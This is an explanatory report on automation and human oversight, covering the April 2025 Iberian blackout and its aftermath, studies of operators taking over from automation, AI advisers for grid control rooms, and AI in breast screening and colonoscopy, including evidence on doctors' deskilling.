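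Other countries automate more of this work. About half of the comparable equipment on the French grid switches automatically. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically during a seven-second fault, and EPRI thinks this helped prevent a collapse. The Swedish fault began differently, so it is only partial evidence about Spain.

According to POWER, the panel's published simulations show that larger reactive margins, meaning more absorbing capacity in reserve, could have prevented the cascade. This does not establish that automatic reactors would have saved the Spanish grid. Automatic switching is one way to use such a reserve, but the result depends on how much capacity there is, where it is and when it acts. For example, an automatic reactor near Granada set to connect at 420 kV would not yet have connected when the transformer tripped at 417.9 kV.

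The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and that only equipment with continuous automatic control could have limited the voltage. Albustami and Taha tested this kind of control on a 2,000-node model network adjusted to imitate the Iberian conditions. When the renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, a fall in their output started a cascade that split the network within seconds of the first trip. None of the plants tripped when they instead adjusted their reactive power in response to the voltage.

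The result is encouraging, but the model differs from the Spanish grid. Its first plant trips after about 15 seconds instead of 57, and its voltage rises more slowly. The panel's static models also fell short, reproducing only 3 to 4 kV of the 16 to 17 kV voltage rise at Granada, which took about a minute. Without a model that fully reproduces the rise, nobody can be certain how much correction would have stopped it.

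### Automation that worked against the operators

Much of the equipment that acted in the final minute was automatic, and most of it belonged to somebody other than Red Eléctrica.

Overvoltage relays protect a plant's own equipment, so an owner may reasonably want them to be sensitive. But tripping too soon can harm the grid, because a plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power. Spanish rules therefore required generators to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel found that many protection settings didn't follow the rules or didn't suit the system. Some relays had thresholds that were too low, and some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass.

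Spain's voltage rules left almost no room for error. They allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, so an older plant could legally disconnect while the grid was still within its permitted range.

Rooftop solar added a disturbance that the control room couldn't observe. Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could monitor or control most installations below 1 MW. Rooftop inverters disconnect when the voltage at the house gets too high. Homes that had been supplying themselves then drew on the grid, which looked like a rise in demand. The panel could trace this only because two inverter manufacturers volunteered their data, as pv magazine reports. The data show rooftop systems tripping as the transmission voltage rose.

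Some plants also responded to prices automatically, or nearly so. EPRI describes renewable plants across Spain that cut their output when the market price turned negative and raised it again when the price recovered. Spain had no general limit on how fast they could do so. These swings affected voltage as well as the balance between generation and demand. The effect on voltage is smaller on a grid where plants control it.

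The last defence was automatic load shedding. When generation falls short of demand, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below 50 hertz. Relays then disconnect blocks of customers until supply and demand match. The schemes in Spain and Portugal worked as designed. But high voltage was causing this shortage by disconnecting generators, and cutting off customers raises the voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines. In Albustami and Taha's model, the voltage at the remaining plants climbs to 31% above normal as the relays shed load, and those plants disconnect too. EPRI thinks load shedding may have made the overvoltage worse in the real event. The panel recommended that grid operators redesign their defence plans to handle fast changes in voltage.

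### The restart

Most power stations need outside electricity to start. After a total blackout, engineers begin with stations that can start on their own, many of them hydroelectric, and connect other plants and customers to them step by step, keeping generation and demand balanced throughout. They can also import power from neighbouring countries. Spain did both, importing power from France and Morocco.

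Several attempts to restart the grid from inside Spain failed, including those in Galicia, Levante and Andalusia, and engineers had to re-energise these regions from neighbouring zones. Voice communications failed at some power plants and local network companies. Even so, Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored by 0:22 the next morning, and Spain's by about 4:00.

CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, later inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company, and published its report on 30 September 2026. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) described its criticisms in October. CNMC considered the recovery "swift and effective", but found that nobody had ever tested the whole restart process. Some stations in the contingency plans weren't available on the day, so engineers had to use others. CNMC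 wants Red Eléctrica to monitor these stations more closely and to prevent planned outages from coinciding.

People restored the grid, improvising where the plan failed. They also had working grids in neighbouring countries, because the collapse barely affected the rest of Europe. How long Spain would have needed on its own is unknown.

### The dispute over blame

The panel had no mandate to assign liability. Its members included one person from Red Eléctrica and three from CNMC, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), although an Austrian and a Hungarian led the work. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, told reporters that there was no single cause and described "a perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026). Each party could therefore emphasise the factors for which others were responsible.

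Red Eléctrica (2025) argued in June that the accumulated events went far beyond the N-1 criterion, the standard that a grid must survive the loss of any one component. UKERC, drawing on Red Eléctrica's report, says that some of the thermal power stations engaged to control voltage appear to have underperformed, "perhaps critically so". The panel's evidence partly supports this. Several large conventional generators met their reactive-power reference less than 75% of the time, but the panel did not say that they had broken the rules, because some may have had exemptions.

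The review that Iberdrola and Endesa paid for starts its account earlier, with years of persistent overvoltage in Spain. It says that planners had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling units for 28 April than for any earlier day in 2025. One generator had dropped out the night before, and nobody replaced it. If the grid was already fragile at noon, the N-1 defence is weaker. Albustami and Taha's model gives this some support: in its stressed state, 33 of 74 single events set off further trips. But they had deliberately placed one plant very close to its trip point, so the result illustrates the danger without establishing what the real grid could have survived.

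CNMC's president, Cani Fernández, told a Senate committee that the mechanisms available on the day were sufficient to run the system properly, according to El Español's *La CNMC confirma que no señalará a ningún responsable en su informe* (2026). CNMC has an interest here too, because it approves the rules. UKERC points out that Red Eléctrica had already identified the gap in renewable voltage control and was waiting for regulatory approval to close it. Fernández denied that CNMC had left the proposal untouched for five years.

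The October 2026 criticism doesn't settle this argument because it concerns the restart, not the causes of the collapse. CNMC is handling possible rule breaches in separate sanction proceedings. It expects to close about fifty of these proceedings in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's case until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of the European grid even with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. The simulations therefore don't support the claim that a lack of inertia was to blame. Some people also blamed renewable energy itself. Renewable plants did contribute because of how Spain had them operate, but plants of the same type would have helped if they had controlled voltage.

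### What has changed since

A new version of Spain's voltage-control procedure, P.O. 7.4, began to take effect on 17 March 2026. It replaces a version from 2000 that made conventional generators responsible for voltage control. The new version includes renewable plants, so a solar farm can respond to the voltage instead of following a fixed ratio. Of all the changes since the blackout, this one most directly addresses the fault in the power-factor example.

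Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has also relied on reinforced operation, its term for running more gas-fired plants to keep the grid stable. According to university figures cited in El Español's *La CNMC deja en la oscuridad las causas del apagón* (2026), adjusting power-station schedules to keep the grid secure cost 2,413 million euros in 2025 and another 1,004 million by mid-March 2026. The cost was already 1,222 million in 2024, so reinforced operation can't account for all of the 2025 cost. CNMC has asked Red Eléctrica to explain how it calculates reserves and decides how many gas-fired plants it needs.

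The panel advised grid operators to analyse the automatic activation of reactors in detail and to consider a common European approach where appropriate, according to the trade publication Enlit World. The panel also wants every country to keep voltage within the 380–420 kV range, which would widen the gap between normal operation and disconnection.

### The five powers on 28 April

The operators switched equipment by hand all morning, so they had not lost their skill to automation in the way Bainbridge feared. In the last minute they had too few responses and too little time, which is the difficulty that Ashby's law describes. The automation that harmed them followed settings chosen by other people. Automatic voltage control in the plants would have extended the operators' effective authority into the 38 seconds when no person could act.

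**Setting goals and limits.** The government and CNMC could set limits, but they couldn't be sure that equipment was configured to match them. If a plant's relay had a different voltage threshold from the one in the rules, the rule had no effect. Levante-EMV's *La CNMC reclama medidas para mitigar los cambios bruscos de tensión* (2026) reports that CNMC has since recommended stronger periodic inspection of protection systems and checks on plants after their first certification.

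**Knowing what was happening** was the weakest of the five. Control rooms cannot see rooftop panels, and they often have no reading of the voltage that a plant's relay measures, because the relay sits behind a transformer. Red Eléctrica also learned only afterwards how well conventional generators had supported the voltage. Under the old procedure, it took twelve samples an hour and counted the service as delivered if at least nine were right. That was enough for paying the generators, but it gave no warning during the hour.

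Nobody could intervene in the final seconds, but there had been hours beforehand in which to act. High voltage had disconnected a large consumer at around 10:30. Endesa gave EPRI recordings of calls between control rooms, in which Red Eléctrica's operators mention a shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south. They cite the market's merit order, which calls on the cheapest plants first, as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings don't show whether the operators thought they could override the merit order. If they had the right to do so but didn't feel able to use it, their effective authority fell short of their formal authority for reasons unrelated to any machine. Endesa is an interested party, so this remains a possibility that CNMC's proceedings might confirm or rule out.

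Engineers were able to restore the grid with help from abroad and a plan that nobody had fully tested. But a grid cannot run without automatic protection, so the realistic aim is a faster and better-rehearsed restart.

The panel published a detailed explanation within eleven months, but it couldn't establish why some plants had disconnected, because fault records were missing. Even a regulator with full legal powers may be unable to hold anyone to account for those disconnections, because it may be unable to determine whether a relay was wrongly set or who set it.

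## Automation and AI advisers in grid and nuclear control rooms

Spain's grid operators were still switching equipment by hand on the morning of the blackout, so that case can't show what happens to operators who have stopped doing the work. Psychologists study this by giving people an automated task, letting the automation fail without warning, and measuring how well they take over. Bainbridge predicted that they would do it badly, and laboratory experiments, mostly on students, support her prediction. Simulator studies with nuclear operators mostly found no such loss of performance, and the researchers disagree about why.

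The disagreement matters for electricity grids because governments and companies are now paying for AI software that recommends actions to control-room operators.

### Eighteen experiments on taking over

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as process control, air traffic control and directing drones. The researchers counted a system as more automated if the machine did more of a given function or took on later functions in the sequence described by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

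The researchers expected a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the researchers pooled rankings instead. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is:

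τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

Suppose people take over best after low automation, worst after medium and in between after high. Of the three pairs of levels, performance rises in one (medium to high) and falls in two (low to medium and low to high), so τ = (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.33. A value of +1 would mean that performance always rises with automation, and −1 that it always falls.

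| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the result for awareness is uncertain. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. Tau also measures an effect's consistency, not its size. A two-second delay in taking over and a two-minute delay could give the same tau, even though only the longer one might cause a city-wide blackout.

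The loss was sharpest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that people lose track of what is going on when a machine chooses for them, because making the choice themselves keeps them aware of it.

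The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's own group. There is stronger support for the wider finding that no moderate degree of automation gave the benefits without drawbacks. Where people need to be able to take over, the researchers advise keeping them involved in both choosing actions and carrying them out.

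### Nuclear operators in full-scale simulators

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that these results apply to trained professionals. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four older studies from nuclear control-room simulators.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant. The researchers expected them to lose track of it, and looked for signs in awareness scores, task performance, video, simulator logs and interviews. An expert also pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track of what the plant was doing. The researchers found 17 probable cases. After specialists examined each one, Jamieson and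 Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

Their reanalysis of a 1998 study raised a more basic problem with measuring automation. They tried to calculate how automated each of six realistic scenarios had been by counting and timing the automatic actions and subtracting the manual work. Depending on the formula, almost any classification was possible, and they couldn't reproduce the one that three plant specialists had made beforehand. A researcher can increase automation by one step in a laboratory task without changing anything else, but many automatic devices and manual jobs overlap in a reactor, so "more automation" may not mean anything precise there.

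The other two studies, both from 2002, dealt with procedures. Nuclear operators follow written instructions that list each check and action. A computerised version can display the steps, check readings or carry out some of the steps itself. At a simulator belonging to the French power company EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. However, the participants worked alone rather than in crews and didn't have to use the system. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them as mostly engineers on one slide and as licensed operators on another.

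The last experiment is the strongest of the four. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. Their awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction, although the rise was only just statistically significant. The predicted effects on workload and failure handling didn't appear.

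### Why the results differ

Three of the four researchers who wrote the meta-analysis, and one other, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) that this experiment hadn't tested their prediction. They point out that a valve in the plant failed while the software guiding the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose their automation or get wrong advice from it, so it is unsurprising that working software doesn't make a crew worse at dealing with a stuck valve.

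They are right about this, so the experiment instead suggests that crews can handle a plant fault at least as well with automated procedures as without. That supports the optimists, but the experiment does not show what crews would do if the procedure software stopped or displayed an instruction to open the wrong valve.

Wickens and colleagues also criticise the measure of awareness. Operators had to say how important particular readings were at a given moment, which a well-trained operator could do from general knowledge without knowing whether a certain valve was open. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare that with performance when something went wrong. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real loss.

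The operators' own ratings conflict with the awareness scores. Their answers about problems with being out of the loop fit the lumberjack effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning counted this as support for it. Such ratings can be wrong, since people may feel detached and still perform well. But a crew's report of trouble keeping up deserves some weight alongside a test of general knowledge.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. The meta-analysis itself also gives them some support. Four of its experiments tested pilots, air traffic controllers or military personnel on fairly complex tasks. Only two of those measured how well people took over manually, and neither found a loss in performance. Two experiments are too few to establish that professionals are immune to the lumberjack effect, but the evidence for the effect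 comes overwhelmingly from novices.

Qing Tao, a nuclear engineer, compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear control rooms. More automation improved performance and reduced mental workload, but it also reduced operators' awareness of the situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning argue elsewhere that simple and complex systems are fundamentally different, so results from one don't apply to the other. If so, results from reactors may not apply to grids. A reactor crew has long written procedures and watches one plant, while a grid operator deals with thousands of devices owned by other companies, including some devices she can't see.

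None of these experiments lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's claim about skill. A person can lose track of a process within an hour, but forgetting how to run it takes months or years. The licensed crews had learned and practised their skills before they came to the simulator. A fair test would compare operators who have used the automation for five years with similar operators who haven't, with both groups working without it.

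### How an AI adviser for the grid works

An AI adviser looks for ways to prevent a grid overload and leaves the decision to the operator. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and part of the German one, developed GridOptions to find useful switching actions for the next day's grid. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, studies AI assistants for electricity networks, railways and air traffic. The simplified example that follows shows the five steps of the general method.

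The software forecasts how much power each line will carry, using predictions of weather, demand and generation and the list of lines that will be out of service. Suppose that at 17:00 three identical lines will carry 1,000 MW from two power stations to a city. Each line will carry 333 MW, which is within its safe limit of 450 MW. But if one line failed, the other two would have to carry 500 MW each, so the grid would break the N-1 rule.

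A grid operator can reroute power by opening and closing switches. With 20 switches there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, slightly more than a million. If a computer needs a tenth of a second to simulate each one, trying them all will take 29 hours. A machine-learning model trained on many earlier simulations can pick out 50 promising combinations, which the computer can check in five seconds. But the model may overlook the best combination without the operator ever finding out.

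A conventional physics program then tests each candidate in simulation, including what would happen if a line failed. The program catches many of the learned model's bad suggestions, so the model only has to include good candidates among its suggestions.

| Option | Normal load on each line | Load after the worst single line failure | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 333 MW | 500 MW, an overload | Breaks the N-1 rule |
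| Give the 400 MW station a line to itself and leave two lines for the 600 MW station | 300, 300 and 400 MW | 600 MW, an overload | Worse than doing nothing |
| Cut generation here by 100 MW and raise it near the city | 300 MW | 450 MW, exactly at the limit | Generators want payment |
| Keep a fourth, identical line in service instead of repairing it today | 250 MW | 333 MW | The repair has to wait |

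The software discards the second option, which appears safe until the simulation takes a power line out of service. It ranks the fourth option first because that option costs nothing today and leaves the largest safety margin. Someone had to decide beforehand how to weigh cost against safety margin and whether to count a late repair as a cost.

If the operator knows that the fourth line needs urgent repair because a crew found a cracked insulator on it, she chooses to pay the generators. The software cannot take the crack into account if nobody entered the crew's report.

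The example also shows how an adviser can confidently give bad advice. The example covers only how much power the lines carry, but keeping a fourth line in service also raises the voltage, as reconnecting lines did in Spain before the blackout. An adviser that didn't model voltage could have recommended the same thing, and checking its arithmetic wouldn't have exposed the problem.

An operator can't properly check an AI adviser's recommendations against the adviser's own forecast. If the forecast has missed a bank of rooftop solar panels, every option the adviser lists will contain the same mistake. She needs measurements or a second model independent of that forecast.

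The first and third steps analyse information, but the ranking begins to choose an action, and Onnasch and her colleagues found the sharpest loss where automation moves from one to the other. Their result suggests having the operator propose an action first, then having the software test it and show others. This would take the operator longer, but she would keep practising the part of the job she'd need if the software failed. Trials should test whether this works in a control room, and they should include some wrong recommendations and some days without the tool. A trial in which the adviser is always right can't measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

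### When many companies have advisers

A good AI adviser might still cause trouble if every company on the grid had one. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated this possibility in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND. The "operators" in their model are companies, not control-room staff. Some generate power, and others, called load aggregators, buy it for groups of consumers.

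Each company tries to improve its own payoff. Generators want low costs, aggregators want the benefit of supplying their customers, and all of them lose if supply and demand don't match. A single score for the whole grid combines these payoffs. In each round of the model, one randomly chosen company can change how much power it produces or buys, unless a communication fault has cut it off.

The company usually picks an action with a high payoff, but not always:

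probability of an action = exp(T × its payoff) ÷ the sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available actions

A higher T makes the company stick more closely to the best action. If T = 1 and three actions have payoffs of 3, 2 and −2, the company picks the −2 action about once in 200 turns. Over 1,000 turns, it is almost certain to pick it at least once.

In the main experiment, companies with AI can consider every possible action, however drastic, while companies without it consider only actions close to what they are doing now. The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten and then twelve companies of each kind. At each level, they ran the model 50 times, with 1,000 rounds per run.

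With a few AI-equipped companies, the grid's score rose and stayed high. With more of them, it rose faster, but more of the runs later fell to a much lower score and stayed there. Rare bad moves caused these falls. A company without AI can make only small mistakes, which the next company can correct, but a company with AI can make one so large that the others may be unable to compensate, particularly if they are the wrong kind of company or have already reached their limits.

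Tapia and colleagues also tested three other advantages that AI might bring: more frequent decisions, fewer communication faults and a stronger preference for the best action. None of them caused the decline. AI with all three advantages didn't cause it either when it could consider only nearby actions, but the grid settled at a lower score in that case than it reached with a few unrestricted AI users.

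So the result is mostly about large, uncoordinated moves. The model's AI companies have more options than the others but don't choose among them more carefully. A real tool that considered more options would presumably also be better at avoiding terrible ones, but the main experiment doesn't combine those two abilities. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce the published model they started from, and their paper hasn't been through formal peer review.

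A popular article by RAND goes further than the paper and states that operators without AI "struggled to make sense" of the AI users' unexpected moves. The model can't support that claim because the simulated companies don't try to understand one another. In the paper, the companies without AI stabilise the grid because their limited options keep their mistakes small.

The simulation is still a useful argument for limiting how far an AI-guided company can move in one step. Spain had a related problem before the blackout because it had no general limit on how quickly renewable plants could change their output when prices changed. Such a limit would be easier to enforce than a rule about what kind of software a company may use.

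### What grid companies let AI do in 2026

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how much the utilities it regulates rely on AI. It gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, together with their policies and procedures for it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* (2026) reports the inquiry under a headline about an audit and a "growing dependency". The inventories aren't due until mid-November, so there are no findings yet.

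The commission's definition of AI covers systems that make predictions or recommendations as well as those that make decisions. This is sensible, since an adviser can shape a decision without formal authority to make it. The commission is concerned about false outputs, hidden reasoning, bad configuration and cyberattacks, and plans to compare the utilities' procedures with accepted frameworks for governing AI.

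An inventory will show the regulator where companies use AI, but somebody has to switch the AI off to find out whether they could manage without it. Two utilities might both report that they use AI to predict outages, even though one still has experienced planners who can do the job another way and the other's have all retired.

Most of the AI uses that Utility Dive describes do not involve direct control of grid equipment. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and detecting early signs of equipment trouble. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data about vegetation. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find spare network capacity for large new customers. Utilities elsewhere use AI to forecast weather and demand.

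Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support control-room operators in real time. The department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon Web Services on software that could advise operators during wildfires, hurricanes and attacks, according to a laboratory announcement republished by AZoM. The partners plan to test it in the laboratory's operations centre. They want to combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of grid physics, because language models sometimes invent answers.

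None of these accounts describes a grid operator that lets AI switch high-voltage lines without a person's approval. RAND's is the least clear. It says grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, which could mean that the AI disconnects the damaged section automatically or that it only locates the fault for an engineer. Relays and other conventional automation have long disconnected equipment without human approval, so whether a machine is called "AI" doesn't reliably indicate whether it can act alone.

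In some customers' buildings, AI acts without anyone approving each decision. RAND modelled two of these applications for a bitterly cold week in Europe. One adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and the other moves electricity use to cheaper times of day. In the model, the first more than doubled the energy held in reserve and cut average costs by about 10%. The second hardly changed prices but improved reserves and smoothed demand. The building owner can still choose the temperature, but a grid operator may see only that demand has changed, much as Spain's operators couldn't see rooftop panels switching off.

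Some people in the industry think it is adopting AI too fast. Dej Knuckey, a columnist for the trade publication RTO Insider, argues that the industry needs to define "reliable AI" before bringing unpredictable software into systems that engineers designed to be predictable. That's fair, but an adviser and an automatic controller need different definitions. An adviser can be wrong fairly often and still be useful if people catch its mistakes, while a controller that acts alone has to be safe even when nobody is monitoring it.

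### Advice that people can check

Whether an operator can catch a mistake depends first on time:

time to check = warning time − time to compute − time to act

Suppose the software warns of an overload 15 minutes ahead and takes one minute to find options, and the switching takes four minutes. The operator then has ten minutes to check the options. If she needs five minutes to examine each one properly, she can examine two. With six minutes' warning, she has one minute, so she has to approve or refuse the top recommendation without examining it properly.

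In the ten-minute case, the adviser can give her more effective authority. It finds options she wouldn't have thought of, and she can reject them for reasons the software doesn't account for. In the one-minute case, her approval adds almost nothing. She has the formal authority, but the people who chose the software's data and ranking rules have most of the effective authority. If the switching goes wrong, she may also become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because the log will show her approval.

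Todd Hay, a researcher at the Pacific Northwest laboratory, says in the announcement on AZoM that people can't keep up with data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. He wants tools that turn complex information into something people can use to make informed decisions. Even with such tools, nobody can make an informed decision that quickly, so automatic equipment has to handle the change itself. Advice can help only with what people do before or after it, such as keeping more generation in reserve.

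Control over goals and limits depends largely on who sets the ranking. An operator who can ask for the safest option instead of the cheapest has some control over the goal. If only the supplier can change the weights used in the ranking, the grid company has given up part of that control, even though its own staff still operate the grid.

To know what is happening, operators need to see the forecast behind the advice and have some measurements that don't pass through the adviser. Showing which options the software rejected, and why, would also help. In the example with four lines, a note that the simulation left out voltage would be more useful than a 94% confidence score.

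An operator who rejects the software's first recommendation needs an alternative and enough time to carry it out. Grid companies could set a minimum checking time for each type of decision and test it in a simulator with real crews. If a warning leaves less time than that, the software should either take a cautious action that engineers have approved in advance or leave the grid to its ordinary protection systems. Asking an operator for hurried approval is worse than either option, because it slows the response without adding any judgement.

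The experiments can't show whether staff could still work without an adviser after using one for several years. Companies can find out by running regular shifts without it, first in a simulator and then on quiet days. Operators who joined after the adviser was introduced should do this most often, since they have no earlier practice working without it.

Accountability depends on what the system records. A log that contains only "operator approved option 1" would make the operator look responsible whatever had happened. It should also include the forecast, the other options, the software version and how many seconds the operator had to decide. An investigator could then tell whether she ignored a clear warning or never had time to read it.

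## AI in cancer screening and colonoscopy

Hospitals already count how many cancers and precancerous growths their doctors find, so medicine offers better evidence than control-room simulators of how months of working with AI affect a person's skill. In a Swedish trial, breast-screening clinics used AI to choose which X-rays needed a second radiologist, and found more cancers with much less work. In Poland, doctors who had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel found fewer when working without it than they had before AI was introduced. Clinicians in both countries still made the medical decisions, unlike in a Utah scheme where AI renews prescriptions without a doctor.

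### How AI shares out the reading

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) because a single reader misses more cancers. This takes a lot of radiologists' time, which is scarce. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

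The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a different arrangement within Sweden's national programme. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. A commercial program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 or higher, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image. The radiologists were told to read the image first and switch the marks on at the end.

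The program flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk. Radiologists were supposed to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could also take any difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

Most of the saving comes from reading examinations twice only if they score 10. Double reading 1,000 examinations takes 2,000 readings. In the trial, 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so 1,000 examinations would need 928 single readings and 72 double ones, or 1,072 readings in all. That is 46% fewer, close to the trial's actual reduction of 44%.

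### What the Swedish trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers followed the women for two years to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round.

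| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with almost no extra false alarms. Most of the 76 additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early could help. But 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue. Some *in situ* cancers never cause harm, so treating them doesn't help the patient.

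The interval-cancer result is weaker than some coverage suggested. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces the journal's announcement, says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so whether AI reduces interval cancers is still unknown. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper that favours AI in screening, also calls the reduction non-significant. The result does rule out an increase of 20% or more, which the researchers had decided beforehand would count as AI being no worse.

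Two randomly chosen groups of the same size should develop about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. AI found 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up in the next two years. The 65 extra diagnoses could be cancers that would have surfaced later or harmless ones that would never have surfaced, and some of the difference could be chance. Later screening rounds should help to tell, because if AI mainly finds dangerous cancers sooner, those rounds should find fewer in the AI group.

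### What the radiologists decide and what the score decides

A radiologist still reads every examination and decides whether to recall the woman. Radiologists recalled women after only 38.9% of the examinations that the program had flagged as extra-high risk. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist has to read each mammogram.

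The AI's score determines whether a second radiologist reads the examination. More than nine in ten examinations in the AI group had only one reader, so if that radiologist missed a cancer, there was usually no colleague to catch it.

The score also affects how the radiologist looks, because it was visible in the worklist before the radiologist opened the images, although the marks stayed hidden at first. Hernström and colleagues showed the score early hoping to make readers more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms about low-risk ones. But when the program wrongly gives a cancer a low score, the only radiologist reading the images starts out expecting to find nothing. The interval-cancer result makes it unlikely that this did much harm overall, but detection of a particular kind of cancer could still be worse. AI-supported screening found 31 invasive lobular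 cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, against 40 with standard reading, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Another design keeps the human judgement independent of the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI score was high enough, the case went to a meeting even when neither radiologist had noticed anything. This arrangement protects radiologists from the AI's influence but still requires two of them to read each mammogram, so a screening programme that is short of staff may not be able to use it.

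### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths called polyps. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them during the procedure. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software marks suspected polyps on the live video.

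Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reviewed colonoscopies that the same 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

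Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

Bainbridge's argument about fading skill predicts a fall like this, but the detection rate on days with AI makes the cause less clear. On those days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than the 22.4% they found without AI but less than the 28.4% they had found by themselves a few months earlier. Their own searching may have deteriorated so much that the AI made up for only part of the loss. Alternatively, the patients or working conditions may have changed, which would lower detection with and without AI.

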